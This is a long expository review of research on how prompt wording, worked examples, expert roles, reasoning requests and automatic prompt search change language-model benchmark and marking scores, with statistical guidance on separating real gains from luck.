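Hua and colleagues ran each template once per question. Meincke and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran each question 100 times, which makes it possible to compare success rates instead of single answers. They tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, collecting 19,800 answers per prompt from each model.

The results for "Please" and "I order" show how large effects on single questions can cancel out in the average. On the ten questions where one wording helped GPT-4o most, its success rate was 22 to 61 percentage points higher with that wording, which adds up to about 3.2 extra correct answers per run of the test. On the ten where the other wording helped most, the success rate was 28 to 63 points higher, which adds up to about 4.0. The net difference is 0.8 of a question, or 0.4 points on a test of 198 questions.

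All twenty of these differences were significant at the 1% level, whereas chance alone would produce about two such results in 198 comparisons. But Meincke and colleagues could not explain why certain wordings suited certain questions, so an evaluator could not have used these differences to choose a wording in advance.

On the test as a whole, one comparison between the two wordings was statistically significant. The share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly in a majority of runs was 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please" than with "I order". This is poor evidence that politeness helps, because the team made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and GPT-4o did slightly better with "I order".

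The instruction about answer format had a larger effect. The standard prompt told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is (insert answer here)", and another version left this line out. The effect of including the line depended on how consistent a model had to be to pass a question:

| Model | Right in all 100 runs | Right in at least 90 | Right in at least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +8.6 points | +5.6 | +1.5 |
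| GPT-4o mini | +12.1 points | +10.1 | −1.5 |

Neither difference in the last column is statistically significant. The format line made the models more consistent on questions they could usually answer, but there is no good evidence that it helped them answer more questions correctly in a majority of runs. Perhaps the models wrote longer replies without the line, which left more room for their reasoning to vary. Scoring may also have contributed, since free-form answers are harder for a program to extract, and the report does not describe how the team extracted them.

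### When a wrong format is a real failure

A tolerant judge works best for testing whether a model can answer the question. But some users also need the answer in a particular form. For example, software that reads a model's reply may fail if one label is different.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a prompt that asks for a diagnosis in JSON, a format in which a program finds each value by its label. The prompt requires the labels "answer" and "explanation". With the original wording, the model correctly identifies chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and uses the required labels. When some of the words are changed, it gives the same diagnosis but labels it "My answer is". A doctor would understand this reply, but a program looking for the label "answer" would not find the diagnosis.

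It makes sense to score content and format separately. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right but puts only 80 of those answers in the required form. The 90% score measures its knowledge, and the 80% score measures how often the software would receive a usable correct answer. A prompt that raises only the second score reveals no new knowledge, but it is still an improvement for the developer.

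Alkaeed also measured the effects of rewording more broadly, on about 100 medical exam questions. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% after word substitutions and to 94.2% after changes to sentence structure. Llama 3 and three medical models had similar drops. The paper's conclusion presents a fall of this size as a loss of accuracy, but its results table doesn't separately measure correct answers, and two of its four measures compare how similar texts are. At least one substitution also changed the meaning, replacing "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are much older than the 2026 study, so it reveals little about how current systems handle medical questions.

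### A model that marks also has a prompt

Using a language model as the judge removes one kind of error but adds another prompt, whose wording could also affect scores. Hua and colleagues checked their ARC-Challenge results with GPT-4o-mini as a second judge and got nearly the same scores, but they did not test other wordings of the judge's instructions. The judging task was also easy, since it only required comparing a short answer with the correct one.

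Marking an essay is much harder. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. They made 27 marking prompts by combining three choices:

- **Marking criteria:** none, a condensed version, or the university's full rubric.
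- **Expected grades:** nothing, the usual distribution of grades, or that distribution with a warning not to bunch marks in the middle.
- **Procedure:** give a mark directly, assess each criterion separately, or choose a degree class before a mark within it.

The team used about 150 assignments to choose, for each model, the prompt that produced marks closest to the human marks. The errors below are in marks out of 100 and are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes.

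| Model | Criteria in best prompt | Expected grades | Procedure | Error across the 27 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Condensed | Distribution and warning | Each criterion separately | 8.8 to 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Distribution | Degree class first | 10.5 to 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | Distribution | Each criterion separately | 8.6 to 11.9 |

Each of the three models had a different best prompt, and none of those prompts included the full rubric. Adding the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by about 1.3 marks and made almost no difference to the other two models. Instructors might reasonably expect the full rubric to help, so they have good reason to test a marking prompt before using it.

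These prompts differ in content as well as wording, so the experiment doesn't test paraphrasing alone. Chance may also explain why some prompts did best. GPT-5.4's error varied by only 0.7 marks across the 27 prompts, so another sample of assignments could easily have produced a different best prompt. Gemini's range of 3.3 marks is harder to attribute to chance.

The best prompts also differed between universities. Rank correlations between universities' rankings of the prompts ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median near zero. Corsi and colleagues warn that the differences may be noise, because Cambridge contributed only 27 assignments and Nottingham 32. Either way, an instructor can't assume that the best prompt for one university's assignments will also be the best for another's.

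The models also made similar mistakes. On a separate set of 608 assignments, all three erred in the same direction 63% of the time, compared with 19% expected from independent errors. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human marks least. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right. In Hua and colleagues' study, the students' marks are better evidence for the judge's scores than the second model's agreement is.

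All three models gave weak assignments too many marks and strong ones too few. When human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. If a model marks free-text exam answers in the same way, its marks could hide much of the benefit of a better prompt. The human marks are also an imperfect standard, since correlations between two human markers on comparable work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in earlier studies that the team cites.

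### Reasoning models and the remaining sensitivity

Asking a model to reason step by step changes more than the wording of a prompt, and the effect depends on the subject. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which combines results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The large gain from reasoning at EPFL is consistent with this, since the courses there were in science and engineering.

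*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), the second report in the Wharton series, found that asking reasoning models to think step by step improved their accuracy little or not at all and made them slower. The LSAT scores of the large reasoning models Ku tested also hardly changed between three quite different prompts.

Sensitivity has therefore shrunk most for total scores on questions with a clear right answer, when the scoring accepts any correct form of that answer. Better scoring explains part of this. Another likely reason is that strong models have fewer borderline questions on these tests. A small change in wording is unlikely to matter if a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, but it can have a large effect if the model is right about half the time.

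By that reasoning, a strong model should become sensitive to the prompt again when it takes a test that is hard for it, and small models should remain more sensitive. Ku's two small reasoning models fit this pattern, since their answers often changed between prompts, although their total scores stayed about the same. Corsi and colleagues' results suggest that essay marking also remains sensitive to the prompt, at least for some 2026 models. But they tested those models as markers, so their results don't show how much rewording would change the same models' scores on a difficult exam.

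## Prompts fitted to the question

Some researchers try to raise scores by adding material to the prompt, such as solved problems chosen for each question or an expert role that matches its subject. Any gain can come from better examples, a better instruction, or more computing per question (longer reasoning or several answers to the same question).

Most published methods change several of these at once, so it is easy to credit the wrong one for a gain. In experiments where their effects can be separated, most of the gain came from reasoning and voting. Fitting the examples or the role to each question added about a point or less, and closely matched examples lowered the scores of some reasoning models.

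### Medprompt step by step

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe Medprompt, a procedure they developed at Microsoft for GPT-4. They tested it mainly on MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Despite its name, Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine.

Medprompt first prepares a bank of practice questions with known answers:

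1. A program turns each practice question into a list of numbers, as in EPFL's one-shot prompting.
2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each practice question and gives an answer.
3. The program discards every practice question that GPT-4 got wrong, because its reasoning can't be trusted.

It then handles each test question as follows:

4. The program finds the five practice questions most similar to the test question.
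5. It puts those five, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, in front of the test question.
6. It shuffles the answer options, and GPT-4 reasons and answers. This happens five times, with a new shuffle each time.
7. The most frequent answer becomes the final one.

To compare two questions with number lists *u* and *v*, the program uses their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

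This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The check in step 3 doesn't catch bad reasoning that leads GPT-4 to the right letter, so such an example would stay in the bank.

Shuffling the options reduces the effect of a model's tendency to favour certain positions, such as option A. When the options move, that bias favours a different answer each time and tends to cancel out in the vote. Voting also helps without shuffling when a model is usually right. If GPT-4 has a 70% chance of being right on each of five independent attempts at a question, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if the chance is 40% and the wrong attempts all agree, the vote will be right only 32% of the time.

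### Where Medprompt's gain came from

GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt, compared with 81.4% in an earlier study that used a simple prompt with five fixed examples. To see what each technique contributed, Nori and colleagues added them one at a time:

| Technique | Gain on MedQA | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | +2.2 points | Examples |
| Written reasoning | +3.4 points | More computing, and examples that show reasoning |
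| Shuffling and voting | +2.2 points | More computing |

These figures depend on the order in which the team added the techniques. Averaging each technique's gain over every possible order would divide the total gain more fairly, but it would take far more runs.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that choosing examples similar to the question added roughly one point, or about 14 of the exam's 1,273 questions. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with five fixed examples, its own reasoning and no vote. Medprompt scored 90.2%, which is 3.3 points higher, and voting accounts for about 2.2 of those points. Even if the versions with fixed and similar examples disagreed on only 5% of questions, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points, so the benefit of choosing similar examples is uncertain on this exam.

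The quality of the reasoning in the examples seems to have mattered more. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with reasoning written by clinical experts, 3.1 points lower than with reasoning it had written itself. GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed, and they may have led it to write longer answers too. If so, some of the 3.1-point difference would come from the extra computing.

To avoid designing a procedure that only worked on the questions they had studied, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and did not look at it until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on these held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest. It also beat a zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points on eight further sets of exam questions, in subjects including law, accounting and nursing. The gain on the original medical sets was 7.1 points, so the procedure didn't depend on anything peculiar to those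 sets.

### The same techniques on a reasoning model

A year later, some of the same researchers tried these techniques on o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain zero-shot prompt, nearly six points above GPT-4 with Medprompt. The model also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended, so memorisation of old questions is unlikely to explain its success.

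The team then tested the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview:

- **Five worked examples** significantly lowered the MedQA score. Across all the medical tests, the effect of examples was inconsistent and slightly negative on average.
- **An instruction tailored to the test** had a small positive effect. It named the subjects of a medical licensing exam and told the model to think deeply.
- **Shuffling and voting** raised the score on every test.

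The tailored instruction comes closest of the three to testing better wording, but it also included a request for more thought. In a separate experiment, the team compared a prompt describing an emergency that required a quick answer with one instructing the model to take its time. The model generally reasoned longer and scored higher with the second. A few words in a prompt can therefore make a model use more computing, which an evaluator who compares only the wording may overlook.

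The comparison with the original GPT-4 score is also flawed. According to the 2024 paper, Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, while the 81.4% came from the first release of GPT-4. Some of the 8.8-point gain may therefore come from the newer model, though the 86.9% figure above suggests that a good part of it does not.

The cost of each extra point rose steeply. On all of MedQA, GPT-4o with worked examples scored about 88% for roughly $5, GPT-4o with Medprompt about 92% for $50, and o1-preview with a five-way vote about 96% for $500. Some MedQA questions are mislabelled or ambiguous, so 96% may be close to the highest achievable score.

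### Similar examples that mislead

One explanation for the harm from examples was that people had written them for weaker models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving small and medium-sized reasoning models long, high-quality solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, as examples. For each test question, a program retrieved the most relevant solved problems from a collection of 114,000.

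The examples lowered the scores of all five models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, one example lowered scores by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered them by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, one example lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and three lowered them by 4 to 8.

In one case, the task was to find ways to fill some of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The retrieved example prohibited certain adjacent pairs. The model should have used the example's method of listing prohibited patterns, but it copied the restriction on pairs and solved a different problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to such failures to transfer a method and to copying when two questions look alike.

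Their main illustration of copying is less convincing. The task was to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model copied from the example the idea that two groups of digits should each add up to 18. This is correct if the number uses each digit once, though they call it a misapplied shortcut. The digits then total 36, so the number is divisible by 11 only if the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The model still had to make the last digit even.

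To prevent copying, Wang and colleagues had the model compare the two questions, extract a general method, and then solve the test question without seeing the example. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%, a gain of about four questions on a test of only 30. The extra steps also use more computing, but the procedure did better than other methods that spend extra computing on each question, which suggests that the examples contributed to the gain.

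More recent large models seem harder to distract. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant material to eight worked examples in a logic test and shuffled their premises, leaving the solutions correct. On hard questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score fell by 9.3%, and the 72-billion-parameter version's fell by 4.9%. Stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their scores with clean examples. Because the comparison was with clean examples rather than no examples, it can't show whether those models benefited from examples at all.

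### Expert roles matched to the subject

An evaluator can also fit a role to each question, for example by telling the model it is a lawyer before a law question. At EPFL, using the course name to choose expert roles made little difference to multiple-choice scores. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested roles much more thoroughly, using 162 of them on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. The paper's current version covers nine open models, all now old, from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

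No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Among the roles, those that matched the question's subject beat those that didn't by 0.4 percentage points, or about ten questions in 2,410. The models also did slightly better when told they were talking to a lawyer than when told they were one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a role gives access to expertise.

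For any given question, though, there was often some role that led to the right answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried to predict the best role in advance, using 70% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Their rules included:

- the role that had done best on the training questions;
- the best training role within the question's subject;
- the role whose description was most similar to the question;
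- the choice of a program trained to predict which roles would succeed.

Another version first used a program to identify the subject, and the program was right 78% of the time. Most of these rules did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. Using the best role for each question scored far higher, but finding that role required the answer key, and some of the gain was probably luck, as at EPFL.

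Roles can still change a model's answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", which controlled for the effect of rewording alone. In all seven models and all five datasets, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases, though more variation does not necessarily mean better results.

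Other results are more favourable to roles. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details such as a name or favourite colour frequently lowered scores. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), retrieved expert roles raised the average answer rating from 4.39 to 4.46 in medicine and from 4.39 to 4.45 in psychology, but answers without a role got the highest ratings in finance, law, science and technology. These ratings reward qualities such as professional framing and depth, so they are weak evidence about exam accuracy.

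### How a program searches for a prompt

A person who tailors a prompt usually tries a version, looks at the mistakes and revises it. Automatic prompt search turns this into an algorithm. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a typical version:

1. Start with a basic prompt for the task.
2. Run it on a set of training questions and collect the ones the model gets wrong.
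3. Give another language model the prompt and the failures, and ask for revised prompts.
4. Score the revised prompts on separate validation questions and keep the best.
5. Repeat from step 2, up to three times in total.
6. Run the final prompt once on held-out test questions.

If *C* is the set of candidate prompts and *V* the set of validation questions, step 4 selects

$$P^{*}=\arg\max_{P\in C}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V} J\big(y,\,M(P,x)\big)$$

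where *M(P, x)* is the model's answer to question *x* under prompt *P*, *y* is the correct answer, and *J* is the mark. The evaluator should report only the score from step 6.

Some programs search for examples instead of instructions. One of them, BFRS, has the model answer training questions and keeps the correct answers as candidate examples. It then draws random sets of these examples, scores each set on the validation questions and returns the highest-scoring set. MIPROv2 searches over examples and instructions together. A language model proposes the instructions, and the program uses the scores so far to predict which combination to try next.

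Both methods produce a prompt tailored to a test, whereas Medprompt looks up new examples for each question.

### How far fixed prompts understated scores

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, used both search methods to check the scores on HELM's public leaderboard, which normally come from generic prompts. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science and medicine. HELM's prompt had no worked examples and did not ask for reasoning.

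They compared it with the same instruction in a new layout, with that layout plus a request for reasoning, and with the prompts that BFRS and MIPROv2 found. These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks:

| Model | HELM's prompt | New layout | With reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
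| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| Average | 60.5% | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 66.2% |

The best method for each model scored about 6 points higher than HELM's prompt on average. A generic request for reasoning, in the new layout, accounted for 5.7 of those points. Searching for examples and instructions added almost nothing on average, although it gave the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, another 1.4 points. HELM's fixed prompt understated these models' performance mainly because it didn't include a request for reasoning, which an evaluator could have added without tailoring the prompt to the test.

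Another experiment supports this interpretation. On a test of medical calculations, Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and examples the same and varied only whether the prompt asked for reasoning. Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4o's average from 19.9% to 26.8% and Qwen3 4B's from 8.7% to 21.7%. o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, did not improve overall.

The new layout made a large difference in one case. It raised Llama 3.3's score on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, from 40.4% to 55.8% without any request for reasoning. Such a large gain suggests that the model had been losing marks under the original prompt because of how it presented its answers.

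A search can also produce a worse prompt. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the programs had only 35 validation questions, so each one was worth nearly three points. The prompt that MIPROv2 chose for Llama 3.3 scored 56.5% on the test, 8 points below HELM's prompt and 12 below the simple request for reasoning. The small validation set may well be the reason. Aali and colleagues ran each search only once, so their margins of error don't include how much results vary from one search to the next.

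### Changes in model rankings

The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Some of these changes are more convincing than others:

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1% and 76.3% | 78.4% and 80.6% |
| Medical calculations | o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% and 21.0% | 34.7% and 35.3% |
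| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 84.0% and 81.1% | 84.2% and 90.7% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points, so the reversal on MMLU-Pro could be chance, but GPT-4o's lead on GSM8K is well beyond that margin. On medical calculations, the change of order means little, but it is important that a 13-point gap disappeared. A reader of the leaderboard would have concluded that o3-mini was much better at this task, but most of the difference arose because Claude had not been asked to reason.

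Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found even less stable rankings when they used a program to search for a separate prompt for each of five models from 2024. They compared the rankings under the original and optimised prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Tau averaged 0.23 over eight tasks when the program changed only the instructions, and 0.36 over three tasks when it also chose examples.

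Five models make ten pairs, and each pair that changes order lowers tau by 0.2, so an average of 0.23 means that about four pairs in ten swapped places. Some of those swaps are probably noise. On OpenbookQA, where the models already did very well and optimisation helped little, tau was −0.11. Models with nearly equal scores can easily change order by chance, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat their searches to see how much the results varied.

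Prompt search can still improve the scores of 2026 models on tasks that are hard for them. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested eight models on chess puzzles before and after optimising their prompts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it. But the new prompts also made all but one of the models more expensive to run, so some of the improvement may have come from extra computing. Several searches found no better prompt and returned the original.

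### Controls for exam style, unequal tuning and extra computing

Testing on held-out questions can catch a prompt that fits only the practice questions, but it can't show whether a prompt is fitted to the exam's style, because the practice and test questions come from the same source. Five retrieved MedQA questions, for example, show a model how such questions are worded and which details tend to matter.

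One control is to compare similar examples with random examples from the same exam. Both show the model the exam's style, so any difference in scores comes from similarity. Another is to use examples from elsewhere. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) took its worked examples from different medical subjects to avoid leakage. An evaluator can also try the finished prompt on a different exam. *The language of prompting* (2023) found that prompts generally transferred poorly between datasets, even for the same model. If the evaluator is comparing the model with students who practised on past papers, learning the style is fair, but the evaluator should say that the model had that practice.

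Tuning can also make a comparison between models unfair. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, as in Medprompt's first step. When one model had its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, the leaderboard order changed noticeably. A developer can cause this without intending to cheat, by reporting results from the prompt that worked best during development.

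Aali and colleagues give an example of such a comparison, from a test of following instructions. With an optimised prompt, the small Qwen3 4B scored 78.8%, just above DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on HELM's leaderboard. But DeepSeek-R1's prompt had not been optimised, so this doesn't show that the smaller model is as good. A fair comparison would use the same search program, practice questions and number of trials for every model, and report the scores before and after optimisation. Even then, the search program may suit some models better than others.

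To control for extra computing, the evaluator should give the plain prompt the same amount as the elaborate one. If the elaborate prompt uses five attempts and a vote, the plain prompt should too. If the number of attempts is the same but the length of the reasoning differs, the evaluator can compare scores at the same total amount of text, counting both what the model receives and what it writes.

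Aali and colleagues counted only the tokens added to the prompt. The request for reasoning added 164 tokens per question, compared with about 1,800 for the prompts that MIPROv2 found. They did not count the reasoning itself, which also costs money, although they limited replies to under 200 tokens. For a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, counting only the prompt would miss most of the cost.

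<!-- For the editor: the brief also asks for the Wharton report on expert personas (2025). It was not among the sources supplied for this section, so it is left out. -->

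## Separating real gains from luck

Suppose an instructor tries eight prompts on a 100-question exam. The scores average 65%, and the highest, 72%, comes from the prompt written for the course. Luck alone would produce about the same seven-point gain if all eight prompts were equally good. To judge a claim that tailoring helped, a reader needs to know how large a gain chance can produce and whether the experiment could distinguish a real gain from a lucky one.

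### What tailoring can add to a score

Let *Y* be the mark, 1 or 0, for prompt *p* on question *q* in run *r*. It splits into five parts:

$$Y_{pqr} = \mu + a_p + b_q + c_{pq} + e_{pqr}$$

- μ is the overall level, the average over all prompts and questions.
- *a<sub>p</sub>* is the prompt effect, or how much better than average the prompt does on the whole test.
- *b<sub>q</sub>* is the question effect, or how easy the question is.
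- *c<sub>pq</sub>* is the prompt-by-question effect, also called the interaction. It is positive if the prompt does better on this question than *a<sub>p</sub>* and *b<sub>q</sub>* would predict.
- *e<sub>pqr</sub>* is random variation between runs.

Researchers who study human exams call this approach generalizability theory, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* draws on it for language models. The three-part variance formula given earlier counts *a* and *c* together as prompt sensitivity, but a study of tailoring has to separate them. In this invented example, two prompts have the same average over two courses of equal size:

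| | Control theory | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Prompt B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Using A for control theory and B for ethics gives 75%, five points more than using either prompt for both courses. Both prompt effects are zero, so the whole gain comes from the interaction between prompt and course. If B had instead scored 70% in control theory and 50% in ethics, A would have been ten points better in both courses, and choosing the better prompt for each would have meant using A throughout.

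The same holds for any set of prompts. The interaction averages to zero over the questions, so the best generic prompt scores μ plus the largest *a<sub>p</sub>*. If a rule picks prompt *t(q)* for question *q*, its gain over the best generic prompt is

$$\Big(\text{average of } a_{t(q)} - \max_p a_p\Big) + \text{average of } c_{t(q)q}$$

The bracket is never positive, because an average can't exceed the maximum. Any gain therefore has to come from the interaction, which must be strong enough to reverse which prompt is better on some questions. Lecture notes can also produce an interaction, since a prompt with control-theory notes may help in control theory and have no effect in ethics.

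### Why each prompt needs several runs

One run per prompt and question isn't enough to separate *c* from *e*. If the model gets a question right under prompt A and wrong under prompt B, A may suit the question better, or the model may be right half the time under either prompt. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which analyses models' ratings of classroom transcripts, can't separate its highest-order interaction from the leftover noise, so it reports the two together. *Brittlebench* rewords each question separately, so no prompt recurs across questions, and its design also can't separate *a* from *c*.

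An easy first check is to run the old prompt again. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that repeating an unchanged prompt on 42 test items changed one outcome, while editing a prompt changed ten, with six gains and four losses. The repeat and the edit started from different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the edit does seem to have changed the model's answers. The six-to-four split is weak evidence that it improved them, because if each change had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would have happened about three times in four.

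When each prompt is run several times on each question, the variation between those runs measures *e* directly. Any differences between prompts that remain after allowing for *e* come from *a* and *c*. Separating them from *e* can take many runs. If a model is right half the time, its success rate over ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The hundred runs per question in the Wharton study were enough to show that its largest differences on single questions were real.

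To estimate how much tailoring could gain, an evaluator can split the runs into two halves, pick the prompt that did best on each question in the first half, and score those prompts on the second half. The evaluator then compares them with the single prompt that did best overall in the first half. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so if the tailored prompts still score higher, that is evidence of an interaction between prompt and question. But this method uses the answer key to pick prompts, and a rule that chooses prompts without using any marks will usually gain less.

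*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained only 4% of the variation in how many ideas a model produced on creative tasks, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 34%. Those shares won't carry over to exams, which leave less room for variety. However, the paper's warning that sampling noise can look like a prompt effect when each prompt is sampled only once also applies to exams.

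Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single ordinary run, and more runs can no longer reduce it.

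### The best of eight answers

A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions scores 25%. The chance that eight independent guesses contain the right answer is

$$1 - 0.75^8 = 0.90$$

A per-question maximum over eight prompts would therefore give this model 90%, although it knows nothing.

A model tends to get the same questions right each time, so its attempts aren't independent. Eight independent attempts with a 65% chance of success would include a correct one 99.98% of the time, far more than the 85.1% maximum at EPFL. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much of a maximum is due to luck.

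Eight runs of one prompt can. Imagine a model that always answers half the questions correctly, never answers a fifth of them correctly, and is right half the time on the other 30%. It averages 65%. Its per-question maximum over eight runs of the same prompt is

$$50\% + 30\% \times (1 - 0.5^8) = 79.9\%$$

If eight different prompts gave a maximum of 85%, changing the prompt would account for only about 5 of the 20 points above the average. Borges and colleagues ran each prompt only once per question, so their results don't allow this comparison.

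### The best of eight prompts

Choosing one prompt for the whole test also invites luck, though less of it. Suppose *K* prompts all have the same true accuracy *π*, and an evaluator tests each on *n* questions. If their errors are independent, the best score will on average exceed *π* by about

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}}$$

Here κ is the average value of the largest of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four prompts, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. If eight prompts each have a true accuracy of 65%, the best score will overstate accuracy by about 6.8 points on 100 questions and about 0.9 points on EPFL's 5,579, an error statisticians call the winner's curse.

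Assuming that the prompts' errors are independent again overstates the role of luck, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the error that all candidates share from the error specific to each. The shared error raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which prompt wins. If any two of the eight prompts get different marks on 15% of the questions, the amount by which luck is expected to inflate the best score on 100 questions falls from 6.8 points to 3.9. The instructor's seven-point lead would then be harder to attribute to luck, but with only 100 questions it would still be an inflated estimate of the real gain.

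*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates how large a gain luck alone would produce in real searches. One search chose among nine candidates using 100 questions that require combining facts from several texts. It reported a gain of 1.3 points, less than the 2.6 points that luck alone would typically have produced. In one case in twenty, luck would have produced a gain of more than 4.6 points.

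Search programs make the problem worse by reusing the same few questions for many rounds. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a selection set. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' messages, and solving school mathematics problems. They then tested the final instructions on 600 other questions. With 16 questions in the selection set, accuracy on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than on the other questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

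They found the same problem in two published search programs, MIPROv2 and GEPA. GEPA has a model read its failures and rewrite the prompt. With 16 selection questions, GEPA's internal scores showed a gain of 18.8 points on the bank messages, but the real gain was 1.2, with a standard error of 1.7. On school mathematics, the internal scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse than the original. The paper that introduced GEPA reported its gains on separate test questions instead.

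### Choosing on some questions and scoring on others

The standard remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on held-out ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is needed even though writing a prompt doesn't train the model, because the bias comes from the person or program that compares the prompts.

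A gain can nearly disappear on questions that weren't used for selection. In one experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), on rating the sentiment of sentences, a search raised accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9% on the questions used for selection, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on the test questions. A larger share of the gain remained in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026). The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.20 on the 24 tasks used for selection and by 0.08 on 500 held-out tasks about different topics.

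Test questions have to be kept out of the whole search, including the feedback. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports an experiment that deliberately broke this rule, using GPT-5 on 64 legal questions about hearsay. With the test questions held out, the search raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4%. When the search program received the same questions as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%.

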